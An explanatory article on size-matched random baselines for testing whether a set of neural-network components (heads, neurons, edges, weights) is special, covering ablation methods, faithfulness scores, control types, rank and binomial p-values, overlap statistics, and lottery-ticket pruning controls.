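# Size-matched random baselines for claims that a set of model components is special

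## What a size-matched baseline is and why size alone earns a score

A size-matched baseline is a control for claims about which parts of a neural network are responsible for an ability. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, often pick out a small set of parts and use a test score to support the claim that the set is responsible for some ability, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The baseline is the score that other sets with the same number of parts get on that test. Without it, the first score is hard to interpret, because almost any large enough set of parts contributes something to the ability, and removing it does some damage.

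*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes using equal-sized random sets as a recommended and common practice. But researchers draw those sets in quite different ways, and the conclusion depends on which method they use.

### Parts, masks and ablation

Most of the studies concern the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its layers update these vectors in turn. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and one MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each producing a single number. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared running sum, the residual stream,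 and the model turns the final sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The weights, which are numbers fixed after training, determine what each head and neuron computes.

Because the outputs add up, the input to any head or MLP block is a sum with one term for each earlier component. A researcher can therefore cut a single connection, or edge, by replacing one earlier component's term in one later component's input, without editing any other component's input.

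A component set is any subset of these parts, whether weights, neurons, heads or connections. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks each part as kept (one) or switched off (zero). A circuit is a component set, usually of connections, that researchers think carries out one task. Its complement is everything else in the model.

"One percent of the model" means little until the kind of part is clear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models it studies, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports that a typical task needed roughly 1% to 3% of a model's connections, but about 25% of the model when whole heads and MLP blocks had to be included. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues,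 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, converts between the two by counting a component as all of its outgoing connections.

To switch a component off, researchers ablate it: they overwrite its output while the model runs. There are three common things to write in.

- Zero ablation writes in zeros.
- Mean ablation writes in the component's average output over some dataset.
- Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, writes in the output that the component gives on a different input, usually a near-copy of the original with a different right answer. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is".

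Zero ablation is the crudest of these methods. Components seldom output zero normally, so zeroing one feeds the rest of the model an input unlike anything in training, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that they also erase less, because they remove only information that varies across the dataset and keep constant information, such as generic grammar. A circuit for choosing "are" over "is" then needs to carry little besides that choice. Studies of weights mostly use zeros because, as far as Hanna and colleagues know, resampling has no counterpart for weights.

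Even zeroing one head requires care. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a script that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads together, so the slice didn't correspond to any single head. Miller and colleagues found that scores depend on the type of ablation, so a baseline is fair only if the comparison sets go through exactly the same procedure as the candidate.

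### The two tests and the faithfulness formula

A keep-only test ablates everything outside a set of components and measures how much of the task the set still does, which bears on sufficiency. A removal test ablates the set and measures how much of the task the rest of the model loses, which bears on necessity. Hanna and colleagues warn against relying on removal alone. Removing one link can ruin performance on a task that also depends on many others, so a set may look very important while missing most of the mechanism.

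Faithfulness measures how closely the model, restricted to the set, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Many studies normalise it like this:

F = (score of set − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

In the verb task, the score is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the model with everything ablated scores −1.0, and the model with only the candidate set running scores 2.0. The fully ablated score is negative because the replacement outputs come from the singular sentence and push the model towards "is". These scores give F = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60.

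With the subtraction, F = 0 means that the set recovers nothing beyond a fully ablated model, and F = 1 means that it matches the full model's score. Without it, the set would score 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.50, and an empty set would score −0.25 instead of 0.

F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 suggests that the set leaves out components that work against the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values as low as −0.85. Instead of this ratio, some teams report a distance between the set's behaviour and the model's, where lower is better, as in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024).

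The same formula, applied to the complement, also measures the effect of removing the set: the loss is 1 minus the complement's F. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses the complement's faithfulness this way to test necessity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the corresponding measure completeness, which is somewhat confusing because a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

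### Why size alone earns a score

If a network has ten components whose contributions to a task add up, and each supplies a tenth of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full one, then any three of them have F = 0.30. A researcher who picked three at random could truthfully report that 30% of the network recovers 30% of the behaviour.

Now let the shares differ. Three components supply 0.20 each, and the other seven supply about 0.057 each. The three big ones together have F = 0.60. A random three still average 0.30, since every component has a 30% chance of being in the draw. (Individual draws now vary, from 0.17 up to 0.60.) So the chosen set is 0.30 above chance. The most that any set could be above chance here is 0.70, if we take F = 1 as the ceiling, and the chosen set has covered 0.30/0.70, or 43%, of the room left:

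share of the room left = (F − F of random sets) / (1 − F of random sets)

The same F of 0.60 means much more for a small set. If the chosen components were 2% of an additive network, a random set of that size would score 0.02 on average, and the chosen set would have covered 0.58/0.98, or 59%, of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1.

The removal test gives the same result. Removing the three big components leaves 0.40 of the behaviour, a loss of 0.60, while removing a random three causes an average loss of 0.30. The excess is again 0.30 and the room is again 0.70. Keep-only and removal tests always agree in an additive network, because the scores of a set and its complement sum to 1.

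Li and Subramani build the correction into their definition of necessity, on the grounds that removing any components reduces the network's capacity. They take the accuracy after removing a control set, subtract the accuracy after removing the circuit, and divide by the full model's accuracy. If the full model gets 90% right, and accuracy falls to 75% after removing the control set and 30% after removing the circuit, necessity is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50. Without the correction, it would be 0.60/0.90 = 0.67.

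Real networks are not additive, so the score a random set earns depends on how components interact as well as on the set's size. Suppose either of two components can do the whole task. A random 30% of a large network's components then includes at least one of the two about half the time, and removing a random 30% rarely takes out both. If the task instead needs every component in a chain of three, a random 30% almost never contains the whole chain, and removing a random 30% usually breaks it.

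| How the task is built | Average F of a random 30%, kept | Average loss from removing a random 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that add up | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two interchangeable components | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| A chain of three, all needed | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Both departures seem to occur in practice. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that removing all blocks of one type from this image model did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage of removing each block alone, which is how a network with backups behaves.

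Random sets of connections behave more like the chain. Mueller and colleagues plot F against circuit size and take the area under the curve, which would be 0.50 for random sets in an additive network. Their random sets scored 0.25 to 0.32. They measured sizes up to half of the connections, then the full model, and joined the points with straight lines. With that procedure, a set that scored zero at every size up to half would get exactly 0.25, and GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.25 or 0.26. In those two models, a random half of the connections therefore does almost nothing on its own. Removing a random half also leaves only a random half, so it destroys nearly everything. At that size, a random set earns almost no credit in a test that keeps only the set, but almost full credit in a test that removes it.

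The share of components in the set is therefore only a first estimate of the chance score. Researchers have to measure the actual chance score on the same model and task.

### Five controls, from loose to strict

A comparison set can match the candidate set in other ways besides size. The controls range roughly from loose to strict, and beating a stricter one leaves fewer uninteresting explanations for the candidate's score.

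A uniform random set matches the candidate only in its number of components, while layer, type, wiring and magnitude all vary. Huang draws 1,000 such sets of five from GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections. A candidate can beat such sets just because its components are in a layer where any damage hurts performance badly.

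A layer-matched random set rules out that explanation because it has as many components in each layer as the candidate and differs only in which ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matches heads layer by layer for this reason. A module-matched set has as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the candidate. Li and Subramani match on type, which makes sense because an MLP block contains much more of the model than a single head does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) states the general idea, which is to hold constant the structural properties that a random set can share with the candidate, such as count and spread over layers, and change only the link to the concept under study.

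A circuit made of connections might outscore a random set of scattered edges just because its own edges are connected. A path-sampled random circuit removes this advantage. It has roughly the same number of edges as the candidate, and they form random but unbroken routes from input to output. Shi and colleagues build theirs by random walks from the input embeddings to the output logits, adding whole paths until the circuit has at least the required number of edges.

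A magnitude-matched control keeps the size of the weights or activations fixed and lets their role vary. It is meant to guard against outlier neurons. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that disturbing them ruins a model's performance in general. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches individual features by how often and how strongly they activate. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead adds random features until the total removed is as large as the candidate's, so the number of features may differ. Kousar and Zia keep the same blocks and shuffle the channels of the change that ablation makes, which alters the content of the change but preserves its size and location.

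A search-matched control repeats the same search where there should be nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the method on a copy of the network with randomised weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. This control is needed because a candidate set is usually the best one a search found, and the best of 1,000 random sets beats the average random set by construction. Scoring the chosen set on fresh examples, as Huang does, corrects for luck with the data, but not for a search so powerful that it can assemble a working set from almost any components.

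A later baseline in this order is not necessarily stricter in every respect than an earlier one. For instance, path-sampled circuits need not match the candidate layer by layer, and a magnitude-matched set may come from anywhere in the model.

With any control, researchers must also decide whether comparison sets may contain members of the candidate. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* allows it. Li and Subramani draw only from outside the circuit, as Huang does for the layer-matched sets, and Shi and colleagues try both for removal. In the ten-component network, random sets of three from the whole pool have an average F of 0.30, but any three from outside the big three have F = 0.17, so the candidate's margin over its control rises from 0.30 to 0.43. Drawing only from outside also changes the question slightly, to whether the candidate's members matter more than the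 components left out. Once the candidate takes up more than half of a layer, too few components remain for a layer-matched set, and *Thought Anchors* had to accept some overlap in its largest sets for this reason.

### Four things "special" can mean

The weakest claim is that a set is better than chance, and it has two versions. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measures how far the damage from removing a set exceeds the average over 20 random sets. Shi and colleagues use a stricter test, requiring the candidate to beat at least 90% of random circuits. A set can score well above the average and still score below many individual random sets, particularly when a few random sets happen to include vital parts.

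A stronger claim is that the set beats one chosen by a simple rule, such as taking the few neurons with the highest activation. *Calibrated concept profiles* notes that ablation gives larger components higher scores, so this rule alone will often beat random sets. If the three largest components in the toy network had F = 0.55, a careful search that reached 0.60 would have added 0.05. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its chosen neurons with equal-sized random sets, high-norm neurons, random neurons matched by module, and much larger random sets.

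A set can also be special because it is specific to one task. Comparison with any number of random sets can't test this, because removing a set that every task depends on also breaks the task in question. The comparison has to be with other tasks. Li and Subramani define a specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove the circuits of the other tasks. If accuracy on addition falls by 40 points when the addition circuit is removed, and by 38 points on average when the other tasks' circuits are removed, the gap is only 2 points, so the circuit is barely specific to addition. Huang likewise ranks a specific contribution one level above an effect that only exceeds matched controls. Ji and colleagues' neurons are special in the first sense but are not meant to be task-specific, and removing them takes scores in mathematics,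 coding, general knowledge and multilingual problems all to zero.

The last claim is that the set is unique, as the phrase "the circuit for addition" suggests. But a network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough for the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, and random draws are nearly useless for detecting this. GPT-2 small has about 481 million possible sets of five heads. If 1,000 of them did a task as well as the candidate, 1,000 random draws would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting even one. The candidate would almost certainly beat every random set drawn, even though 1,000 other sets perform as well. Finding any of them would take a search as thorough as the one that found the candidate.

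## What chance predicts: the statistics of random sets

Suppose a researcher has scored a candidate set and 100 random sets of the same size. Several statistics can summarize how far the candidate stands out. Each measures something different, and a popular one, the z-score, can be badly misleading in neural networks.

### Ranking the candidate

The safest method is to count. If b out of m random sets score at least as well as the candidate, the rank p-value is

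p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If two random sets out of 100 match or beat the candidate, p = 3/101, or about 0.03. Ties count against the candidate, which matters when the score is accuracy on a short test.

The formula comes from assuming that the candidate is one more random set. There are then m + 1 random sets, and the candidate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It has a 1/(m + 1) chance of coming first, a 2/(m + 1) chance of coming first or second, and so on. So p is the chance that an ordinary random set would rank at least this high. A small p makes it implausible that the candidate is an ordinary random set. This conclusion is modest because most candidates come from a search and would tend to rank high anyway.

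When b of m random sets score at least as well as the candidate, researchers often report b/m as the p-value instead of (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is a mistake. On average, b/m correctly estimates the share of all random sets that would match the candidate, but using it as a p-value ignores its margin of error. With 20 draws, a candidate no better than chance has b = 0 or b = 1 with probability 2/21. Both give b/m of 0.05 or less, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 9.5%.

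The uncorrected ratio can also be exactly zero, even though a random draw could produce the candidate itself. Shi and colleagues use this ratio in a side test of whether a model without its circuit still tracks the full model, and they report a p-value of 0.000 for one circuit.

With one added to both the numerator and denominator, the p-value from m random sets can't fall below 1/(m + 1). The minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws, 0.0099 for 100, and 0.0031 for 320. A candidate that beats all 320 random sets gets the same p-value whether its margin is large or small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of draws, which is useful when each draw takes a lot of computation.

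A p-value estimated from only a few draws is noisy. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper about protein structures that uses the same formula, derives the p-value's sampling error. Near p = 0.05, the standard error with 100 draws is about 0.022, so a second researcher with fresh draws could easily get 0.03 or 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 1,900 draws.

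Some researchers choose 19, 99 or 999 draws instead of round numbers. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that with m draws, the false-positive rate is exactly 5% when 0.05 × (1 + m) is a whole number. This makes little difference, because with 100 draws the rate is 5/101, or 4.95%.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula for draws that never repeat each other or the original. Repeats hardly matter when drawing five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, because there are hundreds of millions of possible sets, but they can matter for layer-matched sets. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a candidate with one head in each of two layers has only 143 alternatives. A researcher can score all of them, and the lowest possible p-value is then 1/144, or 0.007. If they instead draw 1,000 sets with repeats allowed, the candidate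 will turn up about seven times and tie with its own score. The lowest p-value will then be around 8/1,001, or 0.008, which is slightly conservative but harmless.

### Testing many candidates

A study that tests 16 worthless candidates at the 5% level has a 56% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. Some of the model's internal activity correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05 because there were many correlations to check.

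The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 16 candidates needs p ≤ 0.05/16 = 0.003125. Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both methods keep the chance of any false positives at 5% or less. Shi and colleagues use Bonferroni to test whether a circuit needs each of its edges.

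These corrections require smaller p-values, so there must be enough random draws for the floor on the rank p-value to reach them. *Calibrated concept profiles* tests neurons for 16 Python constructs against 320 random sets each, which gives a floor of 0.003115, just below the 0.003125 that the first test requires. With 200 draws, the floor would have been 0.005, and no construct could have passed. With 320, eight passed at the end of pretraining. In general, k tests at level α need at least k/α − 1 draws, so 50 candidates at the 5% level need 999.

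Using b/m makes the results meaningless, even though it seems to avoid this problem. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get b = 0 by chance. Those genes will have p-values of zero, which survive every correction because zero is below any threshold.

### Beating nine random sets in ten

Shi and colleagues' requirement that a candidate beat at least 90% of random circuits calls for a different calculation, a quantile test. Suppose first that the candidate beats exactly 90%. Each draw is then like a toss of a biased coin that gives a win 90% of the time, and the number of wins in 100 draws follows a binomial distribution:

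P(w wins) = C(100, w) × 0.9^w × 0.1^(100 − w)

Suppose a candidate set beats exactly 90% of all random sets of the same size. Against 100 of those sets drawn at random, it will win 90 comparisons on average, but it can win more by luck. The chance of 95 or more wins is 0.058, which is just too high for the 5% level, and the chance of 96 or more is 0.024. A candidate therefore has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random sets to show, at the 5% level, that it beats at least 90% of all of them.

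A candidate that wins all 100 comparisons gets a binomial p-value of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, but a rank p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099. The binomial p-value is the chance that a set better than only 90% of random sets would win all 100 comparisons. The rank p-value is the chance that an ordinary random set would come first in a group of 101, and it is larger because some random sets are exceptionally good. So a tiny binomial p-value doesn't mean that the evidence is stronger than in a study that reports ranks.

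The number of draws also limits the share of random sets that a researcher can show a candidate beats. Showing that it beats 90% takes at least 29 draws, and showing 99% takes at least 299, with the candidate winning every draw. Beating 100 out of 100 random sets is therefore not enough to show that a candidate beats 99% of all such sets.

A failed test is weak evidence against the candidate. A candidate set that really beats 95% of random sets has a 44% chance of getting the 96 wins needed to pass. For one that beats 98%, the chance is 95%.

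### The chance that a random set contains everything needed

The chain of three components, all needed, is one case of a general rule. Suppose a task needs m particular components, and losing any one of them ruins it (m now counts components, not draws). If a random set keeps each component with probability p, the chance that it keeps all of them is

P(contains all m) = p × p × … × p = p^m

This falls quickly as m grows, even for random sets that contain most of the network.

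| Share of the network kept | 3 needed | 10 needed | 26 needed | 100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

The formula slightly overestimates the probability when the set has a fixed size, because each component the set includes leaves fewer places for the others. If 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are needed, a random set of 130 heads (about 90%) contains all 26 with probability 0.053, compared with 0.070 from the formula.

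A candidate made of 26 jointly needed heads, 18% of the total, should beat about 94% of random sets five times its size. This follows from the number of needed heads alone. Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random circuits of many sizes, and two of the circuits outperformed even random ones with 90% of the model's edges. They argue that if a circuit accounts for all of the model's behavior on a task, a random circuit should match its performance about as often as it contains the whole circuit.

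The same reasoning shows when a test is too hard. If a share η of the random sets contain the whole candidate, those sets should do roughly as well as it does, so the candidate can't be expected to beat more than 1 − η of all the random sets. Shi and colleagues suggest 1 − η as the upper limit for the share a candidate must beat in the quantile test. A perfect three-component circuit should beat only about 27% of random sets that keep 90% of the network, so a test that required it to beat 90% of those sets would fail it for being small. With 22 or more needed components, the limit rises above 90%, and that requirement becomes reasonable.

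Adding 26 useless heads to a candidate made up of the 26 needed ones barely affects the result. The candidate performs just as well as before, and its chance of beating the 90% sets is unchanged. Random sets of equal size now have 52 heads, but the probability that one contains all the needed heads is still below one in a trillion. Beating random sets, even much larger ones, is therefore no evidence that a candidate is free of unnecessary heads.

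Removal tests have the opposite problem. A random set of 5% of the components includes at least one of 26 needed components with probability 1 − 0.95^26, or about 0.74. If each of the 26 is indispensable, about three-quarters of random removals will ruin the task, which leaves little room for removing the candidate set to do more damage.

All of this assumes that the needed components have no backups, which would shrink the candidate's advantage.

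### How much two random sets overlap

Researchers also compare circuits for different tasks by counting the components they share. Here too, chance alone gives more than zero. If two sets of sizes K₁ and K₂ come at random from N components, the chance that they share exactly k is given by the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k shared) = C(K₂, k) × C(N − K₂, K₁ − k) / C(N, K₁)

For two sets of three from a network of ten components, the numbers are small enough to work out by hand.

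| Shared components | Probability | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35/120 = 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 63/120 = 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 21/120 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/120 = 0.01 | 1 |

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of components two sets share divided by the number of distinct components across both. Two random sets of three components share at least two of them 18% of the time, so two circuits with that much overlap may not be closely related.

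Two random sets of K₁ and K₂ components, drawn independently from the same N, share K₁ × K₂ / N components on average. If each set contains 5% of the components, this is 5% of either set, which is the chance level in *Calibrated concept profiles*. The IoU is about 0.026, because the union is almost twice as large as either set. The two measures are easy to confuse, and doing so gives a chance level that is wrong by a factor of about two.

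Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric formula to test whether circuits from ten language tasks overlap more than chance predicts. The median IoU between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, while two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would have an IoU of about 0.01. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance under this formula. But Hanna and colleagues warn that significance depends on how one models a random circuit, and uniform draws are a poor model of circuits that must connect the input to the output.

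Suppose a network has two layers of ten heads, and each path runs from the input through one head in each layer to the output. A path uses one of the 10 edges out of the input, one of the 100 between the layers and one of the 10 into the output. On average, two random paths share 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/10 = 0.21 edges, while two uniform random sets of three edges share 3 × 3 / 120 = 0.075. The paths overlap almost three times as much, without doing related tasks, because each has to use one of the few edges at each end.

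Real circuits also tend to share routes through the middle of the model. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and that most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. Removing the common edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU only fell from 0.11 to 0.10, so those edges can't fully explain the overlap. The remaining overlap could reflect related tasks, or edges that most but not all circuits happen to pass through, and the uniform formula can't distinguish between these explanations. Path-sampled random circuits would be a fairer comparison.

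### Rare disasters, z-scores and effect sizes

The z-score is the candidate's score minus the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. The number of draws doesn't limit how extreme a z-score can be, so a small number of draws appears to provide stronger evidence with a z-score than with a rank. But the usual conversion to a p-value assumes that random scores follow a normal distribution. In removal tests they often don't, because a few random sets happen to include a vital component, and removing those sets does enormous damage.

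Suppose one neuron is vital, and each random set contains 1% of the neurons. Removing a random set usually raises the model's loss (its prediction error) by about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but removing one that includes the vital neuron raises it by 5.0. Removing the candidate set raises it by 1.0. If we draw 20 random sets, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the vital neuron. If we draw 100, on average one will include it.

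| | 20 draws, no hits | 100 draws, one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in loss | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Candidate's z-score | 45 | 1.7 |
| Rank p-value | 0.048 | 0.020 |

One in every 100 random sets does more damage than the candidate, although a z-score of 45 would be practically impossible by chance if damage followed a bell curve. The z-score drops sharply once the sample includes one of these sets. The rank p-value overestimates the true figure of 0.01 with 20 draws and gets closer to it with 100.

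In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few random sets of real neurons included important ones, and the standard deviation kept growing as more sets were drawn, so it could not serve as a stable unit. The paper therefore measures damage relative to the random average, and adds confidence intervals and a count of the constructs that come out above that average. This count is probably conservative, because the few random sets that cause extreme damage pull the average above the damage from a typical set.

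Ranks handle long tails well, but they don't show how large the difference is. Suppose 1,000 random sets all have a faithfulness between 0.015 and 0.025, and the candidate has 0.03. The candidate beats them all, with p = 0.001, but closes only about 1% of the gap between the random average and a perfect score. Another candidate might close 43% of the gap, as the chosen set in the ten-component network did, but have a p-value of about 0.03 because 3% of random sets do better. A reader who saw only the p-values would pick the wrong candidate, so studies need to report the size of the difference as well.

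## Retraining experiments: lottery tickets against random masks

Many of the experiments with size-matched random masks come from research on shrinking neural networks. Unlike in circuit tests, the researchers choose a set of weights and then train it again. The score therefore measures how well the set can learn a task rather than whether it performed the task in the original network. The experiments are still useful for judging controls because they show how a random mask can match a candidate's size but still be much too easy to beat.

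### The lottery ticket procedure

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights by fixing them at zero. The most common method, magnitude pruning, deletes the trained weights closest to zero. It can often delete more than 90% of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy. But researchers who trained the remaining sparse network from scratch generally got worse results than with the full network.

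Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that this changes if the remaining weights start from the right values. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give every weight a random starting value, and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed percentage of the weights, starting with those closest to zero. The mask records which ones remain.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
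5. Train the sparse network, with the deleted weights held at zero.

The sparse network after step 4 is a ticket. It is a winning ticket if it then trains to at least the full network's accuracy in no more steps than the full network needed. The lottery ticket hypothesis states that large networks with random starting weights contain winning tickets. On this view, a large network contains many tickets, and a few of them happen to have starting weights that make learning easy.

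Deleting the weights in a single round works, but Frankle and Carbin got smaller winning tickets by repeating steps 2 to 4, typically deleting 20% of the remaining weights each time. After 11 rounds, 8.6% of the weights are left (0.8^11).

The first test used Lenet, a small network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Smaller tickets learned more slowly, but even one with 3.6% of the weights did about as well as the full network.

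Frankle and Carbin compared the tickets with two controls. In one, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. At 21% of full size, the tickets learned 2.5 times as fast as these reinitialised networks and were half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialised networks fell below the full network's accuracy at that size, while the tickets didn't fall below it until 2.9%.

The other control was a random mask with the same number of weights. In Lenet, even the reinitialised tickets beat random masks, so the choice of connections helped by itself. Frankle and Carbin suggest that this is because only some parts of a digit image carry information, which makes some connections more useful than others. In their convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, reinitialised tickets did no better than random masks, so the choice of connections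 gave no advantage without the original starting weights.

In deeper networks, the tickets' advantage also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, tickets did no better than reinitialised ones at the usual rate of 0.1. They did better at a rate of 0.01, and also at 0.1 if the rate rose gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

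### Rearranging the mask within each layer

Finding a ticket in 11 rounds takes 11 full training runs, so other researchers looked for ways to pick the weights before any training. SNIP multiplies each starting weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and keeps the weights with the largest products. Each product estimates how much deleting the weight would change the loss. GraSP estimates how deleting each weight would affect the gradients in the rest of the network, and aims to keep those gradients large so that the network learns quickly.

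Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested both methods alongside one-shot lottery tickets. All three had beaten random pruning in earlier work, which seemed to show that they used the training data to find important connections. If so, tickets chosen with corrupted data should perform worse. As a search-matched control, Su and colleagues gave the training images random labels and shuffled each image's pixels separately. They chose masks using this scrambled data, then trained the sparse networks on the real data. These tickets did as well as those chosen with real data.

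Their other main check, layerwise rearrangement, randomizes which weights the mask keeps within each layer. Suppose a mask keeps 300 weights in one layer and 50 in the next, out of 1,000 in each. Rearrangement picks a new random 300 in the first layer and a new random 50 in the second, which gives a layer-matched random set. Again the accuracy did not drop. Su and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-100, a dataset with more classes, and with tickets from repeated rounds of pruning, except that VGG19 lost some accuracy when they used scrambled data to choose the masks for those tickets.

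If the layer counts are all that matters, a search for individual weights is unnecessary. Su and colleagues noticed that all three methods kept a larger share of the weights in early layers than in late ones, so they wrote down a simple formula with that shape. For a ResNet (a network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) with L layers, the share kept in layer l is proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

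They then scale the shares to reach the required total. In a 20-layer network, the first layer keeps 70 times as large a share of its weights as the nineteenth (420 units to 6), unless it reaches 100% and the surplus passes to the next layer. The final layer always keeps 30%. For VGG networks, they divide each share by l², where l is the layer's number, to make the shares fall faster with depth. Within each layer, they choose which weights to keep at random, and they call the resulting networks random tickets.

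The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The full VGG19 scored 93.70 and the full ResNet32 scored 94.62. The last row shows random masks that keep the same share of every convolutional layer.

| | VGG19, 90% deleted | 95% | 98% | ResNet32, 90% deleted | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
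| Lottery ticket | 93.66 | 93.39 | 10.00 | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| SNIP | 93.65 | 93.39 | 81.37 | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 93.01 | 92.82 | 91.90 | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Random ticket | 93.77 | 93.42 | 92.45 | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, equal shares | 91.30 | 89.79 | 86.31 | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |

With 90% of VGG19's weights deleted, an equal-share random mask scores 91.30. Guessing scores 10, so size alone accounts for 81.3 of the 83.7 points between guessing and the full network, or 97%. The lottery ticket looks excellent against this baseline, since it covers 2.36 of the remaining 2.40 points. Against the random ticket it has no advantage at all. (It scores 0.11 points lower, which is about the variation between repeated runs.)

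A uniform random mask over the whole network is nearly the same as an equal-share mask, because each layer has so many weights that all layers lose about the same fraction. Researchers had been using this uniform mask as their random baseline. It matched the tickets in size but not in how the remaining weights were distributed across layers, and this distribution turned out to be most of what the pruning methods had found.

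Accuracy can depend heavily on how a random mask distributes the kept weights across layers. When Su and colleagues reversed their formula, so that later layers of ResNet32 kept larger shares of their weights, accuracy fell to 10.00%. Two random masks of the same size can therefore produce networks with accuracies as different as 10% and 93%.

In the 98% column, the lottery ticket for VGG19 also scores 10.00, the same as guessing. Magnitude pruning compares weights across the whole network, and at this level it can remove almost all of a layer's weights, leaving too few connections to carry information through the network. SNIP has the same problem in some runs, so its average of 81.37 has a standard deviation of 18 points. On CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 1%, the lottery ticket got 1.00, SNIP 10.83, GraSP 68.34 and the random ticket 68.98. A random ticket wins at this level mostly by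 avoiding this failure, so the 90% and 95% columns are better evidence about which connections matter.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, GraSP beat random tickets by 1.2 points in VGG19 with 98% of the weights deleted, but lost to them by 4.5 points in ResNet32. Su and colleagues also got the shape of their formula for layer shares by looking at the tickets from all three search methods. So the searches did find good layer shares, although a simple formula can replace the searches.

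### When the choice of weights does matter

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with larger networks and more methods. They tested SNIP, GraSP, magnitude pruning of the untrained weights, and SynFlow, which scores weights by the strength of the paths they belong to and uses no training data. Neither shuffling the masks within layers nor drawing new starting weights ever reduced accuracy.

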